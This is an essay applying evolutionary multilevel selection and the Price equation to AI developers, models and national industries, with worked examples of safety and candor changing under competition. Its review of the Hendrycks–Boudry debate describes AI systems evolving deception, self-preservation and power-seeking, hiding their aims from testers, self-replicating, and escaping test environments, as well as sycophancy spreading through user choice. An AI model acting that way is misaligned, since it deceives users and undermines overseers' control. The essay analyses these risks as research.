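# Conflicts between levels of selection in AI development

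## How a trait can help a group and hurt its bearer

Suppose an AI developer delays a finished model for three months to make it safer. Rivals release theirs on schedule, and some of the developer's customers switch to them. Everyone is a little safer, including the rivals, because one fewer dangerous fault reaches the public.

A trait can make its carrier less successful while making the carrier's group more successful. Competition within the group then works against the trait, while competition between groups works for it. Evolutionary biologists call this a conflict between levels of selection, and they have argued about such cases since Darwin, mostly in animals. A level of selection consists of units of one kind, such as cells, animals or herds, that grow or vanish at different rates because of their traits. AI development also has several levels. Users favor some models over others,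 markets and investors favor some developers, and states favor some industries, so a trait that spreads at one level can do harm at another.

### Three conditions for natural selection

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals in a population differ (variation), some variants survive and reproduce at higher rates than others (differential fitness), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). While all three hold, the population's make-up will change.

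The list does not include genes. Lewontin noted that offspring could resemble their parents through culture as easily as through chromosomes, and that the "individuals" could be molecules, populations or whole species. The conditions also do not require competition for a scarce resource. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster.

Nearly every company in the AI industry is growing, but a developer that doubles its customers in a year while its rivals triple theirs is still losing ground. Biologists usually measure fitness as the expected number of offspring. For AI, fitness can mean the factor by which a unit's use, copies or resources grow over a period, so this developer has a fitness of 2 and its rivals have a fitness of 3.

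### The problem of altruism

In biology, a behaviour is altruistic if it lowers the animal's own fitness and raises the fitness of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains that intentions are irrelevant, and some of the best examples are insects that presumably have none. A vervet monkey that gives an alarm call warns its troop but draws the predator's attention to itself. A monkey that keeps quiet benefits from others' warnings without taking that risk. Quiet monkeys should therefore leave more offspring than callers in the same troop, and calling should die out. But a troop with many callers is more likely to survive than a troop with few.

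How much fitness a bearer must lose for a trait to count as altruistic depends partly on the definition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism and Group Selection* distinguishes a net loss of fitness from a merely relative one, and notes that biologists commonly call a trait altruistic even when the net loss is zero. The relative definition suits AI better. Under it, a trait is altruistic if it lowers its bearer's fitness relative to others in the same group and raises the fitness of the group. Delaying a model can therefore be altruistic even if the developer is growing fast, and even if its managers acted only out of fear of a lawsuit.

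*Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* (Kramer and Meunier, 2016) gives an example in which altruists can leave fewer offspring than their partners and still gain overall. Animals live in pairs, and each leaves 3 offspring by default. An altruist gives up 1 of its own offspring and adds 4 to its partner's. A pair of non-altruists leaves 6 offspring in total, while a pair of altruists leaves 12, or 6 each. In a mixed pair, the altruist leaves 2 and its partner leaves 7.

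In the mixed pair, altruists fall from half of the parents to two ninths of the offspring. But across one pair of each kind, they rise from 3 of the 6 parents (50 percent) to 14 of the 27 offspring (just under 52 percent).

The rise depends on who pairs with whom. If the same animals had paired at random, mixed pairs would have been twice as common as either uniform kind, and the altruists' share would have fallen to about 44 percent. Altruists need to meet other altruists more often than they would by chance, a pattern biologists call assortment. Kinship is its main source in nature, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though a shared preference for the same feeding ground could also produce it. The biologists David Sloan Wilson and E. O. Wilson summarized the logic in 2007: "Selfishness beats altruism within groups. Altruistic groups beat selfish groups."

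### The dispute over group selection

The debate over such traits has been long and bad-tempered. Darwin proposed in 1871 that a tribe with many members ready to sacrifice themselves would defeat most other tribes, even though such members often died childless. By the middle of the twentieth century, many students of animal behaviour, including Konrad Lorenz, assumed that animals act for the good of the species. In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that animals limit their own breeding to avoid exhausting their food, but unlike them he recognised that this required selection between groups. His critics thought he had greatly overestimated the strength of such selection.

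John Maynard Smith in 1964 and George C. Williams in 1966 led the criticism of group selection. Their main objection was a problem that Richard Dawkins later named subversion from within. If one selfish mutant appears in a group of altruists, it receives everyone's help, gives none and outbreeds the rest. Because individuals reproduce much faster than groups do, its descendants can take over before competition between groups has had time to matter. Mathematical models seemed to confirm that group selection could overcome selection within groups only under narrow conditions. William Hamilton had meanwhile offered another explanation for altruism, kin selection. In his rule, an altruistic gene spreads if the recipient's reproductive gain, multiplied by the relatedness of the two animals, exceeds the altruist's reproductive loss. After this work, most biologists dropped group selection.

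In *Williams' Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts*, David Sloan Wilson (2024) identifies two claims in Williams's book and thinks only one has survived. He calls it Williams' Rule. It is the theoretical claim that an adaptation at any level requires selection at that level and tends to be undermined by selection at lower levels. The other claim is that selection between groups is almost always too weak to matter in practice. Wilson spent decades defending group selection against Williams's followers, so his rejection of this second claim calls for some caution. His support for Williams' Rule is harder to discount because it concedes a point to an old opponent.

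Group selection regained support through mathematics. In 1972 George Price published an equation that splits the change in a trait's average into a part due to selection between groups and a part due to selection within them. Hamilton used it in 1975 to show that his own theory and group selection were two ways of counting the same thing. In 1998 the philosopher Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson argued for group selection, which they called multilevel selection, in their book *Unto Others*.

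Evidence from animals came more slowly. In 1970 Lewontin found almost no direct observations to support the many theories of selection on units other than the individual. Wilson's former student Omar Eldakar later studied water striders, insects that hunt on the surface of ponds. He put six males and six females in each group and varied how many of the males were aggressive towards females. Aggressive males got more matings than passive males in the same group, but groups with mostly passive males were more productive because females could feed and lay eggs without harassment. When Eldakar let the insects move freely, females left the aggressive males and gathered around the passive ones, and neither type of male eliminated the other.

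The dispute over group selection continues. Kramer and Meunier report that most biologists regard kin selection and multilevel selection as formally equivalent, but the number of dissenters has grown. In 2010 E. O. Wilson and two mathematical biologists attacked kin selection theory in *Nature*, and 137 biologists replied. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The False Allure of Group Selection*, called group selection a "scientific dust bunny" that collects anything to do with groups and anything to do with selection. Much of the dispute is about which description of nature is more useful, and someone applying the theory to companies doesn't need to settle that. Williams's demand is harder to set aside, because a practice's benefit to a group is no reason to expect it to spread unless someone can point to groups that grew because they had it.

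### Counting members and counting groups

"Group selection" also covers two different processes, which John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler separated in 1988 and the philosopher Samir Okasha examined in *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006). A group's success can be measured by how many members it leaves or by how many new groups it founds. These measures give different results for Kramer and Meunier's pairs. The pair of altruists leaves 12 offspring and the pair of non-altruists leaves 6, so the altruists are twice as successful by the first measure. All pairs are equally successful by the second, because the offspring of each pair stay together as exactly one group.

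For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to counting a group's members is adding up the use of its models. Counting groups means counting the AI labs its former staff have founded. A company could serve a billion people and have no such spin-offs. A small company could lose most of its researchers to three new companies that keep its safety rules, so its way of working would spread while it shrank. Evidence about market share therefore cannot settle a claim about how many spin-offs a developer produces, or vice versa.

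### The levels in AI development

Selection can act at more than two levels at once. Lewontin describes gene variants in house mice that get into more than half the sperm of males carrying one copy, which helps the variants spread. Mice with two copies die or are sterile. If a variant causes sterility, it can replace all the alternatives in a small population, which then goes extinct. Selection favors such a variant within individual mice but acts against it among mice and among populations.

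For AI four levels are enough to sort most cases, though researchers disagree about whether AI development is a selection process at all.

| Level | What varies | What successors inherit | What counts as growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Abilities and manner, for instance how readily a model flatters its users | Weights (the numbers that training adjusts), training data, behaviour learned from an earlier model's outputs | More use, more running copies |
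| Developer | Release rules, spending on safety tests, how managers reward staff | Written policies, habits, the people who carry both to new companies | Customers, revenue, capital, computing power |
| National industry | Laws, subsidies, what a country's developers expect of one another | Statutes, institutions, rules borrowed from other countries | Share of the world's AI use, investment and computing power |
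| World | Nothing, since there is only one | Treaties and common standards | No growth relative to a rival, only better or worse conditions |

The row for model versions is based on *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026). That paper describes families of models that multiply through deployment and distillation (training one model on another's outputs), vary through training, and compete for computing power, capital and attention. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) applies multilevel selection to companies and treats the people and AI agents inside a firm as separate populations under selection.

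Companies and countries do not breed, so their growth needs a different explanation. *Integrating evolutionary theory and social–ecological systems research to address the sustainability challenges* lists three ways in which a human group's traits can spread: the group outlasts or replaces others, other groups copy it, or people move into it. For example, an AI lab with strict release rules might survive a scandal that ruins a careless rival. Competitors might also adopt its rules, or engineers who prefer them might join it. Movement of people tends to make groups alike, and selection cannot act between groups that do not differ. But human groups can stay distinct if newcomers take up the local habits.

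The table includes the world because costs and benefits add up there, but unlike the other entries, it is not itself a level of selection. Lewontin's conditions require a population of units that differ, and there is only one planet, so no practice can spread by making its world outgrow other worlds. Wilson accepts this, but answers that people can deliberately aim for the planet's welfare and copy whatever practices serve it, which would be a decision rather than a contest between groups.

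The safety gained by delaying the model benefits everyone, including rivals, so the developer that delayed it stays just as far behind them. If the benefit went mainly to one country's industry, that industry's faster growth might make up for the developer's loss, but a benefit spread evenly over the whole world gives no industry an edge.

### Selfish at one level, cooperative at another

Behaviour is "selfish" or "cooperative" only relative to a particular level. *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* observes that "individual" and "group" are relative in the same way, since an animal is both an individual in its herd and a group of cells. A cancer cell outgrows its neighbours but can kill the body that feeds them all.

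A trait that helps one group can also endanger others. Wilson asks readers to imagine a Monopoly tournament in which the trophy goes to the team that develops its property fastest. Players who would try to bankrupt each other in an ordinary game work together as teammates, but they still have no reason to help other teams. Wilson adds that in human societies, strong cooperation within groups can lead to warfare between them.

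Companies show a mild form of this conflict. *Re-examining balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection*, a study of Balinese irrigation cooperatives, gives the example of a large firm whose unselfish employees win more business than a competitor whose employees compete with each other. If the firm is an AI developer and its staff discover a fault that rival models share, loyalty to colleagues may well mean keeping quiet about it. Putting the company first would then be selfish toward the rest of the industry, even though it is cooperative within the company.

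### Three conflicts

A developer's interests may conflict with those of the developers and users around it. The delayed model is one example, as is any safety work that burdens one company but also benefits others. Economists would call the shared safety a public good because it benefits people whether or not they contributed to it, so each party is tempted to leave the work to others. If careful developers grow more slowly than careless ones, between-developer selection lowers the industry's average level of care even though no company has lowered its standards.

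User choice may conflict with developer intent. A developer might want its models to be candid, while users keep returning to the version that agrees with them. Sycophancy is the term researchers use for a tendency to agree or flatter at the expense of accuracy. If the sycophantic version gains use faster than the developer's other models, the average exchange with that company's products becomes more sycophantic, even if no one planned it. This is within-developer selection. A developer can counter it by retraining or withdrawing the model, but risks losing users to a rival.

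The interests of a company or a country may also conflict with those of the wider world. In such cases, the group's members cooperate, the group grows, and others copy it, but some of the harm falls on people outside it. For example, a government might exempt its developers from testing rules so that they can outpace another country's developers, and all of them might gain. The people exposed to the untested systems could live anywhere, and most would have no vote in that government's country.

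## Arguments over whether AI development is a selection process

These conflicts can occur only if AI models and their developers undergo selection. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that they do, and that the outcome is likely to be bad for people. His critics mostly accept that selection occurs but dispute what it will produce.

### From variation to selfishness

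Hendrycks argues that AI development meets all three of Lewontin's conditions. Systems vary because a company, an army and a private user want different things from them. Developers retain much of each system in the next one by copying its code, adjusting its parameters or reusing its training data. Some systems spread further than others because customers adopt them and rivals imitate them. Web browsers went through the same process without anything resembling reproduction. Users abandoned Microsoft's Internet Explorer for browsers such as Google's Chrome, and Microsoft later built its Edge browser on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

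Competition between companies and between militaries selects which AI systems spread. A company that lets an AI system act without waiting for approval saves time and money, so rivals that insist on human checks must follow or fall behind. If one firm tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent only not to get caught, the second agent has all the first one's options and more, so it should usually perform better and win more customers. Hendrycks expects deception, self-preservation and power-seeking to spread in the same way. A careful developer cannot prevent this by building a well-behaved system, because someone else will build a less constrained one and grow faster.

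Hendrycks calls a system selfish if its behaviour helps to propagate its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. A program that takes over a clerk's job counts as selfish even if it has no concept of a clerk. A system that helps other AI systems but not people also counts. Such a broad definition makes the conclusion easier to reach but less alarming than it sounds, because much ordinary commercial success meets it.

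His evidence that competition has already eroded safety is a short history of AI methods. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed rules that engineers could inspect. Later systems learned their own strategies, and large language models picked up abilities that nobody had planned, such as explaining how to build a bomb. This history shows developers giving up transparency for performance, but it compares methods rather than companies, so it doesn't show careful developers losing to careless ones.

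Kinship and group membership can sustain altruism in animals, but Hendrycks expects neither to make AI systems altruistic toward people. Kin selection depends on shared information, and people share more of it with cows than with AI systems. (Hendrycks states Hamilton's rule backwards, requiring the ratio of cost to benefit to exceed relatedness. His conclusion still holds, because when relatedness is near zero, kin selection can't favor help that reduces the helper's own fitness.) AI systems do resemble one another, so kin selection would tend to make them favor each other over us. Group selection would favor groups made up entirely of AI systems over mixed groups once people contributed nothing. Such a group might also treat people as viciously as chimpanzees treat other troops.

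The biologist Paul Rainey is more hopeful about mixed groups in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023). If parents' AI devices passed their algorithms to their children's devices, selection could act on the human and the AI as a unit. An AI system in such a partnership would do well only if its family did. However, commercial models spread by download, and their growth doesn't depend on how many children their users have.

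Hendrycks counts nearly all industrial AI development as natural selection. One objection is that people decide which AI systems to build, much as breeders decide which dogs to mate. He replies that competition constrains these decisions, since managers pick the most competitive model because rivals would otherwise win. He therefore sees little use in separating artificial from natural selection. He adds that anyone who thinks selection will be weak must argue that AI systems will adapt slowly, that few different ones will exist and that they will face little competition.

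### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they think it is crucial whether selection is blind or guided by someone choosing with a result in mind. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, and many dogs are meek and obedient because breeders killed aggressive animals or kept them from mating. In their view, Hendrycks uses a minimal definition to establish that selection will occur, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

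One argument draws on a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian. Typical biological evolution proceeds by small variations that pass from parents to offspring. AI developers, by contrast, replace whole designs, copy ideas from competitors and have some understanding of what a change will do. Copying also makes competing companies more alike, which weakens selection between them.

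On this account, a population is domesticated if humans control its reproduction. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by outbreeding other models. If AI systems began copying themselves without supervision, they would "go feral", and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be gravely dangerous. They also warn that a domesticated system may not be safe, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

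A sufficiently capable system might work out what its developers are selecting for and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system must already be selfish to hide selfish aims, so deception cannot explain how selection made it selfish. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but a harmful aim that arose by accident in training could still survive because testers failed to notice it. Boudry and Friederich set this possibility aside as a different, non-Darwinian kind of danger.

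Boudry and Friederich also deny that competition must erode safety. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, and security failures exposed by the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 helped to bankrupt Pan Am. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy. But airline safety is an easy case, because passengers who choose a safe airline are protecting their own lives. Someone choosing a chatbot has much less reason to care whether the same model could help a stranger make a weapon. Nuclear power is a closer parallel, since a meltdown can harm people who never bought electricity from the plant. Its safety probably owes more to regulation than to customers, and Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate because it has many uses and its workings are opaque.

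### Breeders and ecosystems

Two biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, draw a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that ecosystems reliably produce cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs. In Tierra, a simulated world where programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, parasites evolved, and then parasites of those parasites.

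Müller and his co-authors think that some current methods are getting closer to an ecosystem. One is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents produce modified versions of themselves. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry objects that the agents reproduce according to their scores on coding tests that people chose. He seems right about this example, because the machine automates much of the work of selective breeding but people still set the criteria.

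They also object, more convincingly, that developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people control other species. Farmers breed cattle for milk and maize for size, and neither trait makes the breeder's job harder. Boudry points to chess programs, which have far surpassed human players without becoming any harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so this is weak evidence about systems that can write and run code.

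In July 2026, *PNAS* published a condensed version of Boudry's essay as a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*, with a reply from the original authors. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because testers judge complex systems by their behaviour and can miss rare, catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or exploited security holes to do so. They grant that evolution did not produce this ability, but think it could make uncontrolled evolution possible.

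In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders selected for outward traits for millennia without knowing the underlying genetics. He also denies that selection currently rewards deception, since a deployed language model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. This seems too strong, because if a model's flattering falsehoods bring users back, the developer has a reason to keep that tendency in the next version. Boudry nonetheless agrees with his opponents that releasing self-replicating agents should be banned.

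One reader of that essay raised the case of OpenAI agents that broke out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That was a serious loss of control, but it would become natural selection only if escaped agents left copies that differed from one another and some kinds of copy outlasted others.

Much of this exchange concerns whether AI systems will acquire drives of their own. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that language models lack them. Organisms evolved an urge to survive because those without it died out, whereas a language model takes its goals from users' prompts. But a trait such as sycophancy can spread without any drive behind it. A second letter to *PNAS* shows how little selection requires. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to check whether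 AI systems can copy themselves, pass on changes, vary, undergo selection and act on the outside world. They list user engagement and market performance among the selection pressures. Commercial chatbots already face both, even though people control every release.

### When the breeders disagree

The Cooperative AI Foundation's report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares training a model to the development of a single organism. Developers, consumers and regulators then decide which models to use, copy or ban, and their choices resemble the forces that determine which organisms survive. This distinction helps clarify one of Boudry's replies, that AI companies retrain models that deceive people. Retraining is a form of transmission, meaning a change between a model and its successor. Customers can cancel its effect by gradually switching to the least candid model available.

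The outcome also depends on the models that developers supply. The foundation's report describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in which groups of AI agents played a repeated cooperation game and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Groups running on Claude cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time throughout. GPT-4 groups started at around 70 percent and declined, and Gemini groups often fell below 60 percent. These models are now old, but the experiment gives the domestication argument some support, since the same selection procedure produced different results with different models.

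Müller and his co-authors argue that Boudry and Friederich wrongly assume centralized control. In their view, users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which AI systems spread, so a company might select for docility while downstream platforms select for engagement or the ability to evade filters. Boudry replies that domestication has usually had many breeders, with thousands of farmers and dog owners following their own preferences. He argues that such variety makes it less likely that all AI systems will converge on one dangerous type.

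That answer works if each breeder can keep a separate line, as when a shepherd's choice of dogs has no effect on someone else's lapdogs. A chatbot's developer may want candor, while its users want flattery, its investors want growth, and the government wants an industry that beats its foreign rivals, and all of them influence the same few models. Boudry and Friederich list profit, consumer satisfaction, regulation and safety protocols together, as criteria that should keep selfish systems from gaining an advantage. But profit and safety protocols can favor different models, and selection can be expected to produce docile models only where the breeders with power over a model's growth agree that they want docility.

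Neither side of the debate offers a rule for whose aim wins when aims conflict. A regulator with the power to ban a model can overrule everyone else within its territory. Short of a ban, whoever changes growth rates most strongly and most often probably has the advantage. Users can switch models any day, while a legislature may take years to pass a law.

The developers who breed the models also gain or lose users. Suppose two developers' models get equal use. One developer breeds its models to answer candidly 90 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, so the average is 70 percent. If use of the more candid models doubles in a year while use of the others triples, the average falls to 66 percent. A second year of the same growth lowers it to about 62 percent. Candor declines across the industry even though both developers control their models completely and get what they want.

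The levels of selection conflict here because each developer's aim prevails inside its own company, but competition between companies favors the customers' aim. If the candid developer then copies its rival to survive, its choice is as constrained as Hendrycks says. But Boudry and Friederich are right that selection need not favor power-seeking, since in this example it favored flattery.

They could answer that people chose the flattering models, so the selection wasn't blind. Boudry compares AI designed for engagement to cigarettes that tobacco companies design to be addictive, and blames the harm on human intentions. This defends their claim about power-hungry AI, but different selectors with different aims are enough to create a conflict between levels, even if the selection isn't blind and the machines aren't selfish.

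They could also deny that the aims differ much. Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument that the pressure to release models has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools, and notes that newer models score better on alignment tests. If customers reward reliable behaviour, competition also favours safety, but analogies with breeding cannot establish whether customers do. The better scores are also weaker evidence if, as Müller and his co-authors argue, tests can miss the rare failures that matter most.

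Their best answer may be that a government can influence the developers, who act as the breeders. Liability and safety rules can make careless developers grow more slowly, as they did for careless airlines, so that careful developers are no longer at a disadvantage. This could resolve the conflict within one country, but not the rivalry between countries.

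## Splitting the change in safety into parts with the Price equation

In the example of the two chatbot developers, average candor fell although neither company changed its models. In a real industry, the causes of such a change are harder to separate, because customers move between developers and between one developer's models while the developers are also retraining those models. George Price's equation has a separate term for each of these changes. It is an identity, so it holds for any population regardless of why its members grew, and it therefore cannot explain their growth.

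### Deriving the equation

We can divide all use of the industry's models into many equal units, each perhaps a million conversations a day. A unit has a trait value of 1 if it runs on a safe model and 0 if it doesn't, so the average trait value is the share of all use that runs on safe models. A unit's fitness is the factor by which it grows over the period.

A unit that triples counts three times as much in the new average as one that stays the same size. The new average is therefore the average of fitness times new trait value, divided by mean fitness. Multiply both sides by mean fitness, then subtract mean fitness times the old average:

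*mean fitness × change in average = average of (fitness × new trait value) − mean fitness × old average*

Each unit's new trait value equals its old value plus any change, for instance from retraining. Substituting this splits the right-hand side into two terms. The first is the average of fitness times old trait value, minus the product of their averages, which is the covariance of fitness and trait. It is positive when safe units grow faster than the rest and negative when they grow more slowly. The second term, transmission, is the average of fitness times each unit's change in trait value.

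The covariance then splits by developer. A unit's distance from the industry average is its distance from its developer's average plus that developer's distance from the industry average. Distances from a developer's own average add up to zero within that developer, so nothing is left over:

*mean fitness × change in average = covariance between developers + average covariance within developers + transmission*

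A developer's fitness here is the average fitness of its units, and each developer counts in proportion to its use.

### Safety falls at both developers and rises overall

Suppose developers A and B each have 50 units of use. Safe models make up 80 percent of A's use and 20 percent of B's. A reputation for safety attracts customers to all of a developer's models, but existing customers drift towards the less restricted ones. For illustration, suppose a unit's fitness is 0.8 plus the fraction of its developer's use that comes from safe models, minus 0.2 if the unit itself comes from a safe model.

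| | A | B | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use at the start | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Safe use at the start | 40 (80%) | 10 (20%) | 50 (50%) |
| Fitness of safe units | 1.4 | 0.8 | |
| Fitness of other units | 1.6 | 1.0 | |
| Use after one period | 72 | 48 | 120 |
| Safe use after one period | 56 (77.8%) | 8 (16.7%) | 64 (53.3%) |

The safe share has fallen at each developer but risen across the industry, because A had most of the safe models and grew by a factor of 1.44 while B shrank to 0.96 of its original size. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

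Mean fitness is 1.2. A's fitness is 0.24 above the mean and its safe share is 0.3 above the industry's, while B is below by the same amounts, so the covariance between developers is 0.24 × 0.3, or 0.072. Within each developer, safe units grow by 0.2 less than the others, so the covariance there is −0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or −0.032. Nobody retrained a model, so the transmission term is zero. Dividing by mean fitness gives +0.060 from between-developer selection and −0.027 from within-developer selection, which add up to the rise of 0.033.

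### Benefit times assortment against cost

A general rule follows from the way this example sets fitness. Let b be the weight on the developer's safe share (here 1.0) and c the cost to a safe unit (here 0.2):

*fitness = a constant + b × developer's safe share − c × the unit's own trait value*

The constant has no covariance with anything. The developer's safe share covaries with the trait by exactly the variance that lies between developers, and the trait covaries with itself by its total variance. Without transmission, then:

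*mean fitness × change in average = b × variance between developers − c × total variance*

Dividing the right-hand side by the total variance gives b × F − c, where F is assortment, the share of the total variance that lies between developers. The safe share rises only if b × F is greater than c. This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule for kin selection, with F in place of relatedness. In the example, the variance between developers is 0.09 and the total variance is 0.25, so F is 0.36. Since 0.36 exceeds 0.2, the safe share rises.

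Safety would not have spread if the developers had been more alike. If A had started at 70 percent safe and B at 30 percent, with the same benefits and costs, F would have been 0.16 and the industry's safe share would have fallen from 50 to 49.2 percent.

A benefit to everyone, such as the safety gained by delaying a model, raises every unit's fitness equally, so it is part of the constant and does not affect the covariance. Only the part of the benefit that stays with the developer counts towards b.

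The rise in the example does not last. If the same fitness rule continues to apply, the safe share climbs to about 60.5 percent after five periods, then falls to about 47 percent by the tenth, lower than at the start. It falls because A has outgrown B. By the fifth period, B's share of all use has shrunk from half to about a tenth, so most of the remaining variation lies inside A, and F has dropped to 0.14.

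Once B has vanished, F is zero, and so is the between-developer term. A's customers keep moving to its less safe models, so the safe share keeps falling towards zero. A's growth factor also falls, from 1.44 in the first period to less than 1.2 after the tenth. This is Dawkins's subversion from within, and it takes over in this example because the careful developer won. Safety could spread again only if the remaining use were divided between developers that differ in safety, for instance because a new lab opened with stricter rules.

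This later history came from applying the invented fitness rule repeatedly, not from the equation. Warrell, Alesiani and colleagues (2024) point out in *Variational methods for Learning Multilevel Genetic Algorithms using the Kantorovich Monad* that methods based on Price's equation are in general not "dynamically sufficient", meaning that they can't serve as a complete model for simulating evolution. The partition describes only the period it was calculated for, so a large positive between-developer term this year does not imply a positive one next year.

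### When the between-developer term misleads

Now suppose that a model's developer has no effect on its growth. Safe models grow by a factor of 1.2 and all others by 1.0, whichever developer sells them. A still grows faster than B, by 1.16 against 1.04, because more of its models are the safe ones that customers like. The covariance between developers is 0.06 × 0.3, or 0.018. A careless reader would conclude that selection between developers favors safety, although moving a model from A to B wouldn't change its growth.

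Samir Okasha calls such an effect a cross-level by-product, meaning that selection at the lower level has produced the entire difference at the higher level.

Contextual analysis deals with this problem by using one regression to estimate how a unit's fitness depends on both its own trait and its group's average. In the changed example, the coefficients are 0.2 for the unit's own trait and zero for the developer's average. In the original example, they are −0.2 and 1.0, the numbers used in the fitness rule. Multiplying the first coefficient by the total variance and the second by the variance between developers gives the two parts of the total change, much as in Price's partition.

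Contextual analysis also has a weakness. Suppose a chip shortage limits both developers to growth by a factor of 1.2, while customers still prefer the less safe models. Each developer's models then compete for a fixed amount of computing power. A safe unit at A has mostly slow-growing neighbours and grows by a factor of 1.16, while a safe unit at B has mostly fast-growing neighbours and grows by a factor of 1.04. Neither developer outgrows the other, so Price's between-developer term is zero. The regression still shows an effect of the developer's average safety, because a unit grows faster when its neighbours are safer. Biologists call this situation soft selection.

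| Case | Price: between | Price: within | Contextual: developer's average | Contextual: own trait | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety costs the model and helps its developer | 0.072 | −0.032 | 0.090 | −0.050 | 0.040 |
| Safe models grow faster wherever they are sold | 0.018 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Chips hold both developers to equal growth | 0 | −0.032 | 0.018 | −0.050 | −0.032 |

(The figures are covariances, before division by mean fitness. Both methods always reach the same sum.)

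Okasha thinks contextual analysis is preferable on balance, because it can tell a real group effect from a by-product. But he sees soft selection as a difficulty for it, since the method then finds group selection even though the groups are equally successful, which is odd. For AI, the choice depends on the question. Finding out whether a developer's reputation for safety wins customers requires contextual analysis, but Price's partition is enough to show how much of the industry's change came from some developers outgrowing others.

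There may also be too little data for contextual analysis. With only two developers, the regression cannot separate the effect of A's safe share from that of any other difference between A and B, such as lower prices or a better sales team. The AI industry has perhaps a dozen large developers, and their safety records probably correlate with their size, home country and type of customer, so an estimate of b would be unreliable.

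Warrell and colleagues give a more general counterpart to the by-product case. They model a population of individuals in groups, groups of groups and so on, where a group's fitness is the sum of its members' fitness plus a bonus for members that resemble one another, scaled by a single parameter. They prove that when this parameter is zero, selection is expected to raise average fitness or leave it unchanged at every level, so the levels do not conflict. When the parameter is above some critical value, each level below the top has at least one state of the population in which average fitness is expected to fall. The analysis leaves out mutation and uses resemblance as a crude proxy for cooperation, but it shows that levels conflict only if a group's success is more than the sum of its members' separate successes.

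### Why transmission is large in AI

Biologists can often ignore transmission because most genes pass to offspring unchanged, but an AI developer can change every running copy of a model in one update.

In the original example, selection raised the safe share from 50 to 53.3 percent. Suppose A's managers see from the growth figures that the less restricted models are doing better, and at the end of the period they remove the safeguards from half of A's safe use. This makes 28 of the industry's 120 units unsafe, and the safe share drops to 30 percent. Selection still contributes +0.033, but transmission contributes −0.233, seven times as much in the other direction. If B had instead retrained 12 of its 40 unsafe units to be safe, transmission would have added 0.10, three times as much as selection.

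This supports Boudry and Friederich's argument that the breeders of AI have far more control than nature has. Selection still operates, though, because a manager who retrains a model to keep up with a rival is responding to the same growth figures. In the equation, the effect of this retraining counts as transmission. The selection term can therefore be small even if competition caused nearly all of the change in safety, and only evidence about why a developer retrained its models can show whether it did.

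The boundary between the terms also depends on how the analyst classifies changes in use. When a developer switches all customers from an old model to its successor overnight, the natural choice is to treat the customers' use as continuing and count the difference in safety between the models as transmission. If both models stay available and customers choose between them, the shift in use counts as within-developer selection. A wholly new product that wins customers who never used AI before has no predecessor, so the standard equation cannot account for it without an extra term.

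### The economists' version

Economists have long used the same decomposition under other names. To explain a rise in an industry's average productivity, they separate improvement within firms from shifts in market share towards firms that were already more productive. Many versions also include terms for firms that enter or leave the industry. In 2004 the evolutionary economists Esben Sloth Andersen and Thorbjørn Knudsen each applied Price's equation explicitly to economic change. Stanley Metcalfe had already modelled competition in a similar way, with a firm's market share growing or shrinking according to how its efficiency compares with the industry average.

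A common form of the productivity decomposition gives the same answer for A and B. Ten percentage points of market share move from a developer that is 20 percent safe to one that is 80 percent safe, which contributes 0.1 × 0.6, or +0.060. The fall in safety within each developer, weighted by its old market share, contributes −0.028. A cross term, for developers whose market share and safety changed together, contributes +0.001. The last two terms add up to the −0.027 in Price's version.

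The economists' term "within-firm change" can mislead, however, because it covers everything that happens inside a company. If the data are broken down only by developer, they combine the effects of retraining with those of customers moving from one of the developer's models to another. Separating the two requires data on individual models.

Economists and biologists also tend to study different traits. Productivity usually helps the firm that has it, so an economist expects both terms to have the same sign. Biologists developed the grouped version largely to study altruism, where the terms have opposite signs. Costly safety work could resemble either, and the arithmetic is the same in both cases.

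### A version for firms with AI agents

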